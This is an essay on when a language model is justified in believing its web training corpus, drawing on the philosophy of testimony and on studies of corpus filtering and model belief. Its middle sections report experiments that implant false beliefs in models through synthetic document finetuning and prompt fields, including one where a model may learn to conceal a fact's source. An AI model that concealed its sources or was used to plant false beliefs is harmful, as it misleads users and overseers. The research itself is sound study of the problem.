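# When a model is justified in believing its training corpus

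## Training text, testimony and justification

A large language model learns most of what it can state about the world from text that people wrote. This training corpus runs to trillions of words and comes mainly from the web. Some of the writers were careful, but others were mistaken, writing fiction, selling something or lying. People also learn most of their history and science from what others tell them, and the branch of philosophy called the epistemology of testimony asks when a hearer is justified in believing a speaker. We can similarly ask which claims in its corpus a model is justified in believing.

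In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) searched three open training corpora for pages on disputed medical claims, including the claim that antiperspirants cause breast cancer. In Dolma, a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), they sampled up to 100 documents that mention antiperspirants and breast cancer close together, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort them by the side they took. Of those that took a side, 43% supported the claim. The share was 47% in a second corpus, RedPajama, and 54% in a third, C4, though C4 holds only about 30 supporting documents. The samples are small and the percentages rough, but anyone who tried to settle the question by counting pages would find about equal support for each side.

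The medical evidence weighs clearly against a link between antiperspirants and breast cancer, so "probably not" is a fair summary. The American Cancer Society's *Antiperspirants and Breast Cancer Risk*, last revised in June 2026, describes a few small studies that suggested a link and a larger study, of about 800 women with breast cancer and a similar number without it, that found none. A more recent study found a possible increase in risk only among women who had used antiperspirant several times a day from before the age of 30. No major health organization has found conclusive evidence of a link.

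A model trained on Dolma should perhaps hold the claim with 43% confidence, in line with the pages, or reject it, in line with the studies that some of the pages report. If it cannot tell which pages to trust, it might be right to have no view. What it should believe depends partly on how the pages affect the model and partly on what justification requires.

### How pretraining works

Developers first collect a corpus, mostly from copies of public web pages, and filter it. They cut the text into tokens and set up a neural network whose weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, start at random values. The network receives a stretch of the corpus and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then shifts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeats this process over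 the whole corpus.

The quantity that the shifts reduce is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $N$ is the number of tokens, $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the network gives to a token given the tokens before it. The loss is low when the network gives high probability to what the writer wrote. The formula has no term for what the writer was describing.

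*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats pretraining as density estimation, the statistical problem of fitting a probability distribution to data. The training text "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". If $q$ is the distribution of the text and $p$ is the model's distribution, the expected loss equals the entropy of $q$, which the model cannot change, plus a measure of the distance between $q$ and $p$ that is zero only when the two are the same. A model therefore minimizes its expected loss by reproducing the distribution of the text, including its errors.

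A simplified case shows the size of the effect. Suppose that sentences about antiperspirants assert the link to breast cancer 43% of the time and deny it 57% of the time, and that nothing earlier on the page hints at which is coming. A model that gives the assertion probability $p$ has an average loss of

$$-0.43 \ln p - 0.57 \ln (1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.43$, where it comes to 0.68. A model that gave the assertion only 1%, as someone who had weighed the studies might, would have a loss of 1.99, almost three times as high. Further training would push it back towards 0.43.

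On real pages, a false claim about cancer is more likely after the opening of a wellness blog than after the opening of a cancer charity's leaflet, and a model lowers its loss by learning the difference. The training objective can therefore reward a model for representing who tends to write what, and even for representing the facts, where they help to predict the text. But it does not reward the model for preferring the true continuation on the blog.

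Truth might still have some advantage, because true statements are consistent with one another and errors often are not. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied the frequencies would put 50% of its probability on the correct solution. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights put 59% there, and smaller ones showed no preference for the truth. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, models of every size stayed slightly below 50%, which Krestnikov attributes to the length of the solutions. Models did favour the correct solutions over one false rule of a different construction, and Krestnikov has no full explanation of why. These models are tiny,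 and the percentages will not carry over to large ones. But the contrast between random and consistent errors matters for medical rumours, because the antiperspirant story is a consistent error, with the same mechanism (blocked sweat traps toxins in the body) from one telling to the next.

Larger models pick up something closer to truth, but unsteadily. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested copies of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, saved at intervals during pretraining. They showed each copy obvious claims labelled "true" or "false", then asked it to label surprising ones, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that judged claims by how true they sound would do badly. Scores jumped up and down from one copy to the next instead of climbing, while results on common benchmarks held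 steady.

Models that have had later training also reflect their corpora. Jia and colleagues asked four general-purpose chat models about the disputed claims in their study. When the question was whether there was evidence for a claim, 85% of answers denied the claim and 10% supported it. When the question assumed the claim was true ("How does chelation therapy treat cancer?"), 54% denied it and 31% supported it. Support in the answers also correlated more closely with the share of documents that supported a claim than with the number of those documents. The two claims with the highest shares were that fluoride in drinking water raises cancer risk and that magnets relieve arthritis, and none of the three models whose corpora are open denied either.

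### What a web corpus contains

Few developers publish their corpora, but the makers of Olmo 3 did. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the corpus, a successor to Dolma with 5.9 trillion tokens. Ordinary web pages make up 76.1% of it, academic PDFs 13.6% and code 6.9%. Most of the rest is mathematical web pages. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04%.

The web pages came from 252.6 billion documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The developers first used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, pages of unsuitable length, pages full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English, which left about 38.8 billion. Removing exact and near copies reduced the number to 9.7 billion. A classifier then gave every remaining page a quality score. In the mixing stage, the developers dropped low-scoring pages and repeated high-scoring ones. In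 one example, they discard the bottom 40% and use the top 5% seven times.

Deduplication removes most word-for-word copies of a rumour but leaves retellings in different words, and a page that the classifier scores highly may appear seven times. Anyone who treats the corpus as a set of witnesses therefore can't simply count how often a claim occurs in the final mix, because that depends on the classifier as well as on how many people made the claim.

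The score measures how closely a document resembles a chosen set of examples, not whether it is accurate. The classifier for Olmo 3 learned to separate a sample of ordinary web text from a set of good examples, made up of conversations with AI assistants, instruction data and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the general method, in which the developer chooses a high-quality set and the classifier picks out the web documents most likely to belong to it. This resemblance can be largely stylistic. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. All three classifiers they tested gave the new versions higher scores on average, and roughly 5% to 7% of pages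 passed a cut-off that the originals had failed. Rewriting a false claim in this style would presumably raise its score as much as rewriting a true one.

Many projects use the same filters. *OPEN-1B* (2026), another documented training run, takes about 80% of its 450 billion tokens from the web and relies on the quality scores that came with its source collections. Some developers do check accuracy. *AutoData* (2026), a project on selecting pretraining data, instructs Google's Gemini 3 Flash to list only the factual errors in a document that it is confident about. Such checks should catch wrong dates and misattributed inventions, but they are less likely to settle a contested health claim. The checker's own general knowledge also came largely from a training corpus.

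### Learning from more than text

Current models also learn from images, running code and reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. A later stage of Olmo 3's training rewarded it for answers to mathematical and programming problems that a program could verify. The program checked the answers themselves, independently of what anyone had written about them.

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, accordingly treats a system that works from text alone as a limiting case. Such a system can benefit from corrections that people made before training, as when someone repeated an experiment or an editor fixed an entry and the better version went into the corpus. It cannot detect a fresh error, whereas a model that writes a function, runs it and reads the error message can. Reynolds expects each added route to help only with the tasks it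 fits. For example, neither running code nor looking at a photograph will settle the antiperspirant question, and a web search will find newer pages, but those are also other people's reports. For many questions of history, medicine and current affairs, a model with every modern addition remains close to the limiting case.

### Testimony, justification and defeaters

In philosophy, testimony is someone's saying or writing that something is so, taken as a reason to believe it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* counts a belief as based on testimony when someone tells us a thing and we accept it. Much of a training corpus fits this description poorly. Novels and computer code contain no assertions, or none of the ordinary kind, and hardly any web pages are addressed to a model. But the pages on antiperspirants do contain assertions, and the dispute concerns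 text of this sort.

Justification is what makes holding a belief reasonable or well founded. A belief can be justified but false, as when a patient trusts a competent doctor's advice that later research overturns, or true but unjustified, as when a gambler's hunch happens to be right.

A defeater is a reason that removes justification. It may count against the claim, as the study of 800 women counts against the link with cancer, or against the source, as when a reader learns that the author of an alarming page sells aluminium-free deodorant. Further reasons can defeat a defeater (the deodorant seller may have quoted a sound study correctly), which is why philosophers speak of "undefeated" defeaters.

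Philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief. Internalists hold that justification depends on reasons available to the believer, such as what the believer remembers about a source or can say in its favour. Externalists hold that it can depend on facts about how the belief came about, whether or not the believer knows them. For testimony, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the issue as whether a hearer must have beliefs or evidence about the speaker's reliability, or whether it is enough that the speaker is reliable.

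Suppose two models both answer "probably not" to the antiperspirant question. One learned the answer from pages that report the studies, and the other from a manufacturers' publicity campaign that would have run whatever the studies had found. If neither model retains any trace of where its answer came from, and they are otherwise alike, an internalist has no basis for ranking one above the other. An externalist can rank the first higher because only its answer depends on the evidence.

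The central dispute about testimony concerns what a hearer needs before believing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives exact versions of the two main theses:

- Reductionism: a hearer is justified in believing a report if and only if the hearer has positive reasons to think it reliable, reasons that do not themselves ultimately rest on testimony, and has no undefeated defeater.
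- Non-reductionism: a hearer is justified in believing a report if the hearer has no undefeated defeater.

Philosophers have argued for both theses since the eighteenth century, when David Hume defended the reductionist one and Thomas Reid the non-reductionist one. Both seem hard to apply to a model that learns from text alone. The reductionist requires reasons that do not rest on testimony, and such a model has little besides testimony. The non-reductionist lets the model believe testimony unless something counts against it, but if 43% of the pages that take a side support one answer and 57% support the opposite, each of those pages is contradicted by others in the corpus.

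### The model's belief and the user's reliance

Whether a model is justified in believing a claim is a different question from whether its developers or users are justified in relying on its answers, though the two are easy to confuse. A nurse who knows that a thermometer passed its calibration is right to rely on it, even though the thermometer has no beliefs. Similarly, a hospital that had checked a model's medical answers against expert judgement could have good reason to use it, even if the model had no justified beliefs about medicine. Conversely, a user might have no grounds for trusting a model's answer over a random blog, even if the answer expressed a well-founded belief.

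A good deal of recent philosophy about language models and testimony concerns whether people can rely on what models say. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst 2026), for instance, treats the model as the speaker and a person as the hearer, and asks whether the model's statements about its own mind are evidence for what they report. Šekrst compared two families of open models, at many stages of training, with the text they had learned from. The stock denial of having a mind was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example dialogues that developers added later. This suggests that the denial reflects the choice of dialogues and is weak evidence about the model's inner state.

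With a training corpus the roles are reversed, and people are the speakers while the model is in the hearer's place. Asking whether the model is justified in what it takes from them assumes that it has beliefs, and researchers have found ways to test that assumption.

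## What it means for a model to believe a claim

A report that a model believes antiperspirants cause breast cancer could rest on several kinds of evidence. The model might repeat the sentence, though it would also repeat a nursery rhyme. It might assign the sentence a high probability as text, though it could do the same for a false claim made by a character in a novel. Its internal state when processing the sentence might resemble its state when processing true ones. The most telling evidence would be that the model relies on the claim, for example by recommending giving up antiperspirant when asked how to lower the risk of breast cancer, though nobody had mentioned antiperspirant.

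The probability a model gives a sentence is a poor guide to whether it believes the claim, because a model may give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines belief as high confidence in a claim relative to its alternatives, such as Berlin rather than Hamburg as the capital of Germany. Even then the wording can matter, since a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and a longer version of the same sentence with Hamburg. The paper therefore adds a stricter definition, on which a model must also believe everything that follows from the claim and nothing that contradicts it. This definition works better as an ideal than as a test, since people don't meet it either.

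### Criteria for belief

A language model trained to predict text might track the truth because doing so helps it to predict. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) make this argument in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, in reply to sceptics who hold that a model cannot know or believe anything because all it does is predict sequences. They argue that the sceptics confuse what a process selects for with how the resulting system achieves it. Natural selection favoured reproduction, for example, and people still came to track the truth about some things.

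Some researchers propose looking for a model's beliefs inside its network. Economists can find out how likely people think something is by offering them bets, but this doesn't carry over to a model, which has no use for money. Researchers can, however, read and alter every number in the network. One common tool is a probe, a small separate classifier. Researchers run true and false sentences through the model, record its activations (the numbers it computes at some layer), and train the probe to tell which sentences are true using only those numbers.

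Herrmann and Levinstein set four criteria that an internal representation should meet before anyone treats it as belief. Each is a matter of degree.

- Accuracy: the representation is mostly right on settled questions where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: a model that represents "Paris is in France" as true represents "Paris is not in France" as false. Rewording a sentence makes no difference, and the representation also covers combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
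- Uniformity: the same method of reading the representation works across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers.
- Use: the model draws on the representation in working out what to write. If researchers alter the activations so that "umbrellas keep people dry" registers as false, the model should give worse advice about rain.

A probe can score well on a set of sentences without detecting whether they are true. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that scored over 80% on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently picked up something that merely accompanied truth in the original sentences. A probe could also detect whether a claim is easy to verify online or accepted by scientists, rather than whether it is true. Other researchers found some evidence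 against uniformity, since even closely related kinds of sentence about cities can need different probes.

Herrmann and Levinstein use accuracy rather than reasonableness as a criterion for belief because accuracy is easier to test and because true beliefs, unlike merely reasonable ones, explain why a model succeeds. They note that it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading most of the good text on the internet. The accuracy criterion may still look too demanding, because a thinker deceived about everything by Descartes's demon would have false but perhaps reasonable beliefs. A developer who controls a model's corpus could deceive the model in the same way. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that reasonableness might be the better criterion in pure philosophy. Their criterion applies to the representation as a whole, so a model can still hold particular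 beliefs that are false.

A belief also has a place among other beliefs. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, imagine a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but has not ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is the more fragile. They define the stability of a believed claim $P$ as

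$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of claims } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of claims } x},$$

where $x$ ranges over the other claims in the test that the model does not reject, and $t$ is the level of support that counts as belief. To estimate $\Pr(P \mid x)$ they applied a probe to sentences of the form "Given $x$, $P$".

Across 12 models, the average stability of beliefs was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities but only 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs. Among beliefs that had equal support on their own, the less stable ones shifted more when the models were challenged about them in conversation, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The stability estimates depend on the probes, which may have faults like those the negated sentences exposed, but the conversations are a separate check on the estimates.

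### Implanting false beliefs

Nobody can trace most of a model's existing beliefs to the specific pages that produced them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, avoided this problem by giving models new, false beliefs and measuring how deeply the models held them.

Their main method was synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on generated documents that all support a chosen claim. For each claim, they prepared a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, each about 500 tokens long, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open chat model from Meta, on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, which they added partly to stop it from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. Generating the documents cost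 roughly $80 per claim.

They compared this with two other methods. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation) and kept the most effective. To edit the weights directly, they used AlphaEdit, which overwrites a stored association between a subject and an object, one short sentence at a time.

The 24 false facts fell into four classes, from the most to the least plausible:

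| Class | What the model had to go on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Its training data ended before the supposed event | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Before the cutoff | Its training data covered the real event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle | The error is technical | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
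| Egregious | The error conflicts with basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The first measure of depth was generality, meaning whether a model uses a fact in tasks that concern it only indirectly. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model trained on it had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the belief rate was the share of clear answers that fitted the false one. Prompting and training on documents both produced high belief rates for all but the egregious facts. AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often changing one consequence of a fact but not the others.

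Belief usually appeared after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and egregious facts needed more than plausible ones. For one egregious fact, the belief rate on open-ended questions was 80% after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50% after equally long training on 2,000 repeated documents. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description gave the false answer to direct questions about as often as models trained on varied documents, but they used the claim much less in indirect tasks. Changing how credible the people and institutions in the documents seemed made little difference.

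The second measure, robustness, is whether a belief survives scrutiny. Slocum and colleagues told the models that someone had just trained them on a falsehood and that they should answer from common sense. They also asked the models to find the error in a text that asserted the false claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns. One false claim was that Kansas voters had approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022. When warned about false training, the model trained on documents still reported that the amendment had passed, by 52% to 48%. The prompted model immediately abandoned the claim and correctly answered that voters had defeated the amendment.

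Prompted beliefs generally tended to collapse under pressure, while beliefs from documents mostly held. Longer reasoning had almost no effect in tests on Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason before answering. Given up to 1,200 tokens to reason, it changed sides partway through in at most 10% of cases.

The model's belief in the egregious facts stayed brittle. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as the error when asked to criticize a text containing it. For no egregious fact did the model reliably choose the false account when it had to pick between the true and false accounts side by side.

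Contrary evidence, as opposed to argument, had a large effect on all the classes. When a simulated web search returned the true account, belief in the implanted fact fell. But a search result containing the false account moved the original, untrained model about as far in the other direction. The models were responding to whatever claim appeared on an authoritative page, which is a weak sort of sensitivity to evidence.

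The third measure examined the model's internal representations. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true and the corresponding truths as false. This held for both prompting and documents, again except for egregious facts. Since the model so easily abandoned prompted beliefs when questioned, passing this test can't be enough for deep belief.

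Slocum and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts and trained probes to catch the false ones. The probes caught most of them, but missed every false fact from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it. The generated documents used words of surprise far more often than web pages do, so the probes may have detected traces of that wording rather than the model's disbelief.

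The successes with facts from after the cutoff are the weakest evidence, because the original model often favoured the false version already. The real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, were surprising, so false stories in which they never happened seemed more likely. The successes with subtle facts and with facts from before the cutoff are better evidence, because the training had to replace something the model had already learned.

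### False facts in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning needs a separate training run for each new set of claims. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid this by training a single model to believe any claim placed in a marked field of its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger generated about 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas, with documents supporting each, and trained Qwen3-8B on these documents, each preceded by its fact in the marked field. They then filled the field with facts that the model had not been trained on.

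Their belief rate is stricter than the one Slocum and colleagues used. A response counts only if it acts on the fact and never cites the prompt as its source, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions, the original model scored 0.09. Training on 100 facts raised the rate to 0.65, and training on 10,000 raised it to 0.86. In a separate test with 80 facts, the original model went along with the false fact in 30% of responses, but did so without mentioning the prompt in only 8%. The citation rule matters because in most of the responses where the model went along with the fact, it was following an instruction and giving the source.

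The new beliefs were shallower than those from a dedicated training run. The model abandoned them more often when a user pushed back twice, and facts from after the cutoff did worse than the rest because the model kept attributing them to the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger also translated activations from the middle of the network into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms were common when the original model processed a false fact in the field, but in the trained model they were about as rare as for a true fact.

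The trained model may believe whatever is in the field, or it may have learned to treat the field as a special case. The internal result favours belief, but the test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and Sutradhar and Roger define "believes" as "behaves as if it does". They also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using a fact without citing the prompt. The belief rate rose, but they point out that the model may simply have learned not to mention where the fact came from.

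### Fiction and persona

Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, treats language models the way philosophers of science treat maps and scientific models. A map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon when a traveller tries to use it to get around Brussels. One explanation is that norms of use, set partly by the makers, fix what a map represents. The makers of a language model filter its training text and then adjust the model towards answers that people rate highly. Ruyant concludes that the model represents a class of appropriate writing and does not directly represent the world. On this view, talking to a chatbot is a way of engaging in a fiction, to which the user's imagination contributes a good deal.

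If Ruyant is right, a model that writes that cakes bake at 350°F represents only that this is a suitable thing to write. There is some behavioural evidence against this. After training on a false, higher temperature, the model changed its estimates of what bakeries spend on maintenance, which required working out a consequence of hotter ovens. A defender of Ruyant could answer that appropriate writing about a world of hotter ovens would include larger maintenance budgets. Probes don't resolve the disagreement, because on settled questions the true answer is usually also the one that a respectable text would give. But if a model represents appropriate writing through internal states that apply claims about one topic to another and guide its advice, those states function as beliefs, whatever the model as a whole represents.

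The other objection is that a model's answers belong to a character. Developers train a model to play a helpful assistant, but it can also play a pirate or a flat-earther, so a false answer about cakes may be one more role. The experiments are more decisive on this objection, because Slocum and colleagues directly compared role-play with training. A model instructed to pretend that a false fact was true gave the expected answers to plain questions, but did poorly when also told to scrutinize its reasoning. When a wrong answer would do real harm, the pretending model gave that answer much less often than the model trained on documents, at least for subtle facts and those from before the cutoff.

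Researchers trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend. When they removed the instruction, the false belief disappeared. They tentatively suggest that the training changed whatever the model uses for role-play and left its ordinary answers unchanged.

One could still object that every belief belongs to the assistant character and none to the underlying network. That may be right, but it matters little for most purposes, because users interact with the assistant, and its implanted beliefs persisted across coding tasks, estimates and arguments, and in four languages absent from the training documents.

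### Why deep belief can lack justification

A model believes a claim to the extent that, in its ordinary role, it asserts the claim under different wordings, relies on it where it matters, and keeps to it when someone expresses doubt without giving new evidence. This definition is usable without settling whether the model is conscious or what the model as a whole represents. Internal measurements, where researchers have them, strengthen the case. By this standard, Llama came to believe the false baking temperature firmly but the inverse cube law only inconsistently. Some chat models mostly denied a medical rumour when asked for evidence but went along with it more often when the question assumed it was true, so they believed the denial only weakly.

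A model can believe a claim in this sense without good grounds. The problem with the implanted beliefs is how they were produced, since a belief can be false and still justified. The experimenters chose each claim first and then generated documents to support it. How deeply the model came to believe the claim depended on the number, variety and consistency of those documents and on how plausible the claim was to begin with. The same procedure also implanted true facts. Reynolds makes a similar point with the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". The sentence has the same content whether a calibrated instrument produces it or a model writes it because such numbers suit the genre, but only the instrument's reading depends on the lead in the sample.

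Some signs of deep belief can count against justification. In the four-turn debates, the opponent defended the truth, so a model scored well on robustness by resisting a correct objection, often by citing details that the experimenters' documents had invented. A model trained to believe that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios cited a 2018 study by a Dr Elena Marconi, who exists only in that training text. Fierro and colleagues suggest that a model's belief might count as justified if the model can provide a rationale for it, but this model's rationale was as unfounded as its belief.

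A further test by Slocum and colleagues provides the clearest case. They put a notice at the top of every training document stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In one version, the notice also identified which parts were false. When asked, the models could easily tell from the notice that such a document was untrustworthy. Reductionists and non-reductionists would agree that a person who read the notice and still believed the document was unjustified, because that person would be ignoring an obvious defeater. Yet the notices weakened the models' belief only in the egregious facts, while belief in the more plausible falsehoods was about as deep as it had been without any warning.

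## The demand for independent evidence of reliability

Very few false web pages carry a warning. Reductionists hold that a reader who sees no warning still needs a positive reason to think a page reliable before believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this requirement Positive Reasons. These reasons cannot ultimately rest on testimony, so they must come from perception, memory and inference. The view is called reductionism because it holds that testimony justifies belief only through these other sources.

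Global reductionists hold that a hearer needs reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable, whereas local reductionists hold that the hearer needs reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. Suppose a reader finds a cancer charity's leaflet denying that antiperspirants cause breast cancer. A global reductionist would have the reader argue that the leaflet denies the link, that most of what people say is true, and that there is therefore probably no link. The conclusion is only as secure as the middle step, which a local reductionist would replace with a claim about the charity, such as that it is usually right about the causes of cancer.

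### Hume's argument from experience

The classic argument for the demand is in Hume's *Of Miracles* (1748, in a 1910 edition). It runs roughly as follows:

1. We cannot work out by reason alone that one thing in the world goes with another. We infer one from the other only because we have regularly found them together.
2. Reports and the events they describe are no exception, since nothing about a report guarantees that the event happened.
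3. So our confidence in testimony can come only from having observed that reports usually match the facts.
4. A wise person proportions belief to the evidence.
5. So a report deserves as much belief as our experience of that kind of report supports, less whatever counts against it.

Hume illustrates the proportions in step 4 with a hundred favourable cases against fifty unfavourable ones, which support only a doubtful expectation, and a hundred against one, which support a fairly strong one. Confidence should fall when witnesses are few, contradict one another, have an interest in what they affirm, or insist on it too forcefully, and also when the reported event is unusual. Hume thinks an Indian prince who had never seen water freeze was right to want strong evidence before believing in frost.

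Hume counts the occasions on which a report matched, or failed to match, an observed fact. A corpus contains reports but no observed facts to check them against, so weighing the 57% of the antiperspirant pages that deny the link against the 43% that support it would misapply his method.

Scholars disagree about what experience Hume had in mind. C. A. J. Coady, Hume's leading modern critic on testimony, takes him to mean that hearers sort reports into kinds, observe how often each kind matches the facts, and apply the result to the next report of that kind. Faulkner (1998), in *David Hume's Reductionist Epistemology of Testimony*, argues that this reading leaves out the role of human nature. Hume thought people are naturally too credulous, because to understand a statement we picture the world as the speaker describes it. We correct for this by knowing people's motives for speaking. Most are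 inclined to tell the truth and ashamed to be caught in a lie, but some have a motive to deceive.

On Faulkner's reading of Hume, a hearer can assess a report about something they could never observe, provided they understand the person who made it. Hume's hearers gain this understanding partly by dealing with people. A text-only language model can learn about human nature only from what people have written, though its corpus includes a great deal about vanity, greed and fraud.

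### The circularity objection

Coady objects that nobody has made the observations that the global form requires. Suppose a hearer checks what Alice says by asking Bill, and checks Bill's reliability by asking Carly. To check Carly, the hearer must go back to Alice or Bill, which is circular, or on to a fourth person, and so on without end. A hearer who refuses to rely on anyone's word will have too little evidence. As Coady points out, many people have never seen a baby born, and most have never examined the circulation of the blood or the geography of the world. Shogenji (2006) describes the objection in *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs* as a dilemma in which the hearer's evidence is either circular or scarce.

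Shogenji thinks that people can escape it, because they need not observe the reported fact itself. When someone reports snow in Maine, a hearer further south can look for snow on the roof of a train that has come from there. The belief that the train came from Maine may rest on testimony too, so the circle seems to return. Shogenji's solution is to treat the credibility of testimony as a hypothesis to test, without presuming it. Let $C$ be the hypothesis that testimony is generally credible, $T$ the fact that people have made these statements about the snow and the train, and $N$ the hearer's seeing snow on the roof. By the rules of probability,

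$$\text{if } P(N \mid C, T) > P(N \mid T), \text{ then } P(C \mid N, T) > P(C \mid T).$$

The hearer uses only the fact that people said these things. If they were right, the hearer would expect to see snow on the roof, so seeing it raises the probability that testimony is credible. Each such experience adds only a little support, but people have these experiences constantly, and Shogenji thinks the total is enough.

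He also argues that anyone who understands a language already has evidence of this kind. To learn that "amer" means bitter, a learner has to notice that people say it when they taste things the learner also finds bitter. That same experience shows that people are using the word truthfully.

Philosophers can reasonably disagree about whether these replies succeed for people. Neither is available as it stands to a text-only model, because both require observing something other than testimony. Such a model can read another document about the roof of a train but cannot look at one. It learned the word "bitter" from the words that occur around it, without tasting anything.

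Suppose such a model tries to verify an encyclopedia. According to one entry, a town's stone bridge has five arches and opened in 1874, and the model finds a local newspaper article that gives the same number and date. It checks 100 of the encyclopedia's statements this way, and newspapers agree with 94 of them. This would show that the encyclopedia was about 94% accurate if the model knew that the newspapers were right. To check the newspapers, it turns to the council's published minutes, and to check those, it turns to a county history, whose author relied on the encyclopedia. The model would also find a high rate of agreement if the journalists had copied from the encyclopedia, however inaccurate it was. Agreement is stronger evidence if the sources are independent, but the model would have to rely on more documents to establish that they are.

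A visitor to the town can avoid this circularity by counting the bridge's arches, but that won't confirm that the bridge opened in 1874. The visitor is in much the same position as the model when it comes to the date.

### Fricker's argument against gullibility

The local form avoids part of this difficulty, since a hearer can have reasons to trust a particular speaker without having shown that testimony is reliable in general. Its leading defender is Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*. She opposes the idea of a presumptive right to trust, by which a hearer may assume without investigation that any speaker is trustworthy, unless the hearer is aware of strong evidence to the contrary. Her case against it has five steps:

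1. An assertion is normally true only if the speaker is sincere and the belief that the speaker expresses is true.
2. Neither can be taken for granted. People lie and make honest mistakes, and false statements are quite common on some subjects.
3. If a significant percentage of things of one kind lack a property, it is irrational to infer that something has the property merely because it is of that kind.
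4. So it is irrational to infer that an assertion is true merely because someone has made it.
5. A presumptive right to trust would permit exactly this inference, so hearers have no such right.

The web seems to provide ideal examples for her. If hearers need no positive reasons to believe what they are told, then someone who has never heard of a blogger, and so knows nothing against them, may believe whatever the blog asserts. We can roughly quantify step 3 for antiperspirants. Whichever side is right about whether antiperspirants are linked to breast cancer, at least 43% of the sampled Dolma pages that take a side are wrong.

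Not everyone shares the intuition that this would be gullible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from Jennifer Lackey, in which an alien drops what looks like a diary in English. Lackey thinks a reader would be unjustified in believing it, having no reason to assume that it is in English or that the writer was not being ironic. Christopher Green compares this to a case about perception, in which someone suddenly transported to a strange place sees objects through what looks like a window but could be a television screen. Green argues that if this person may believe in the objects without first checking for a screen, it is unclear why the reader of the diary needs further evidence. The parallel is less helpful for the web, where we know that many texts are not what they appear to be.

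Defenders of the presumptive right also argue from the fact that hearers gain knowledge from testimony. They claim that a hearer cannot generally confirm that a given speaker is trustworthy, so there must be a right to trust without confirmation. Fricker denies that confirmation is so hard to get. On her definition, a speaker is trustworthy about a particular statement if the statement is sincere and the speaker is competent, where competence means that the statement would be true if the speaker sincerely asserted it. Hearers can often tell whether both conditions hold by working out why the speaker said it and how the speaker would know.

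Fricker thinks people can ask a stranger the time without vetting the stranger first. The hearer has to stay alert to signs of dishonesty but may assume the speaker is sincere if there are none. The hearer may also assume competence, but only on subjects where people are nearly always right, such as their own names or what they had for breakfast. On other subjects, the hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

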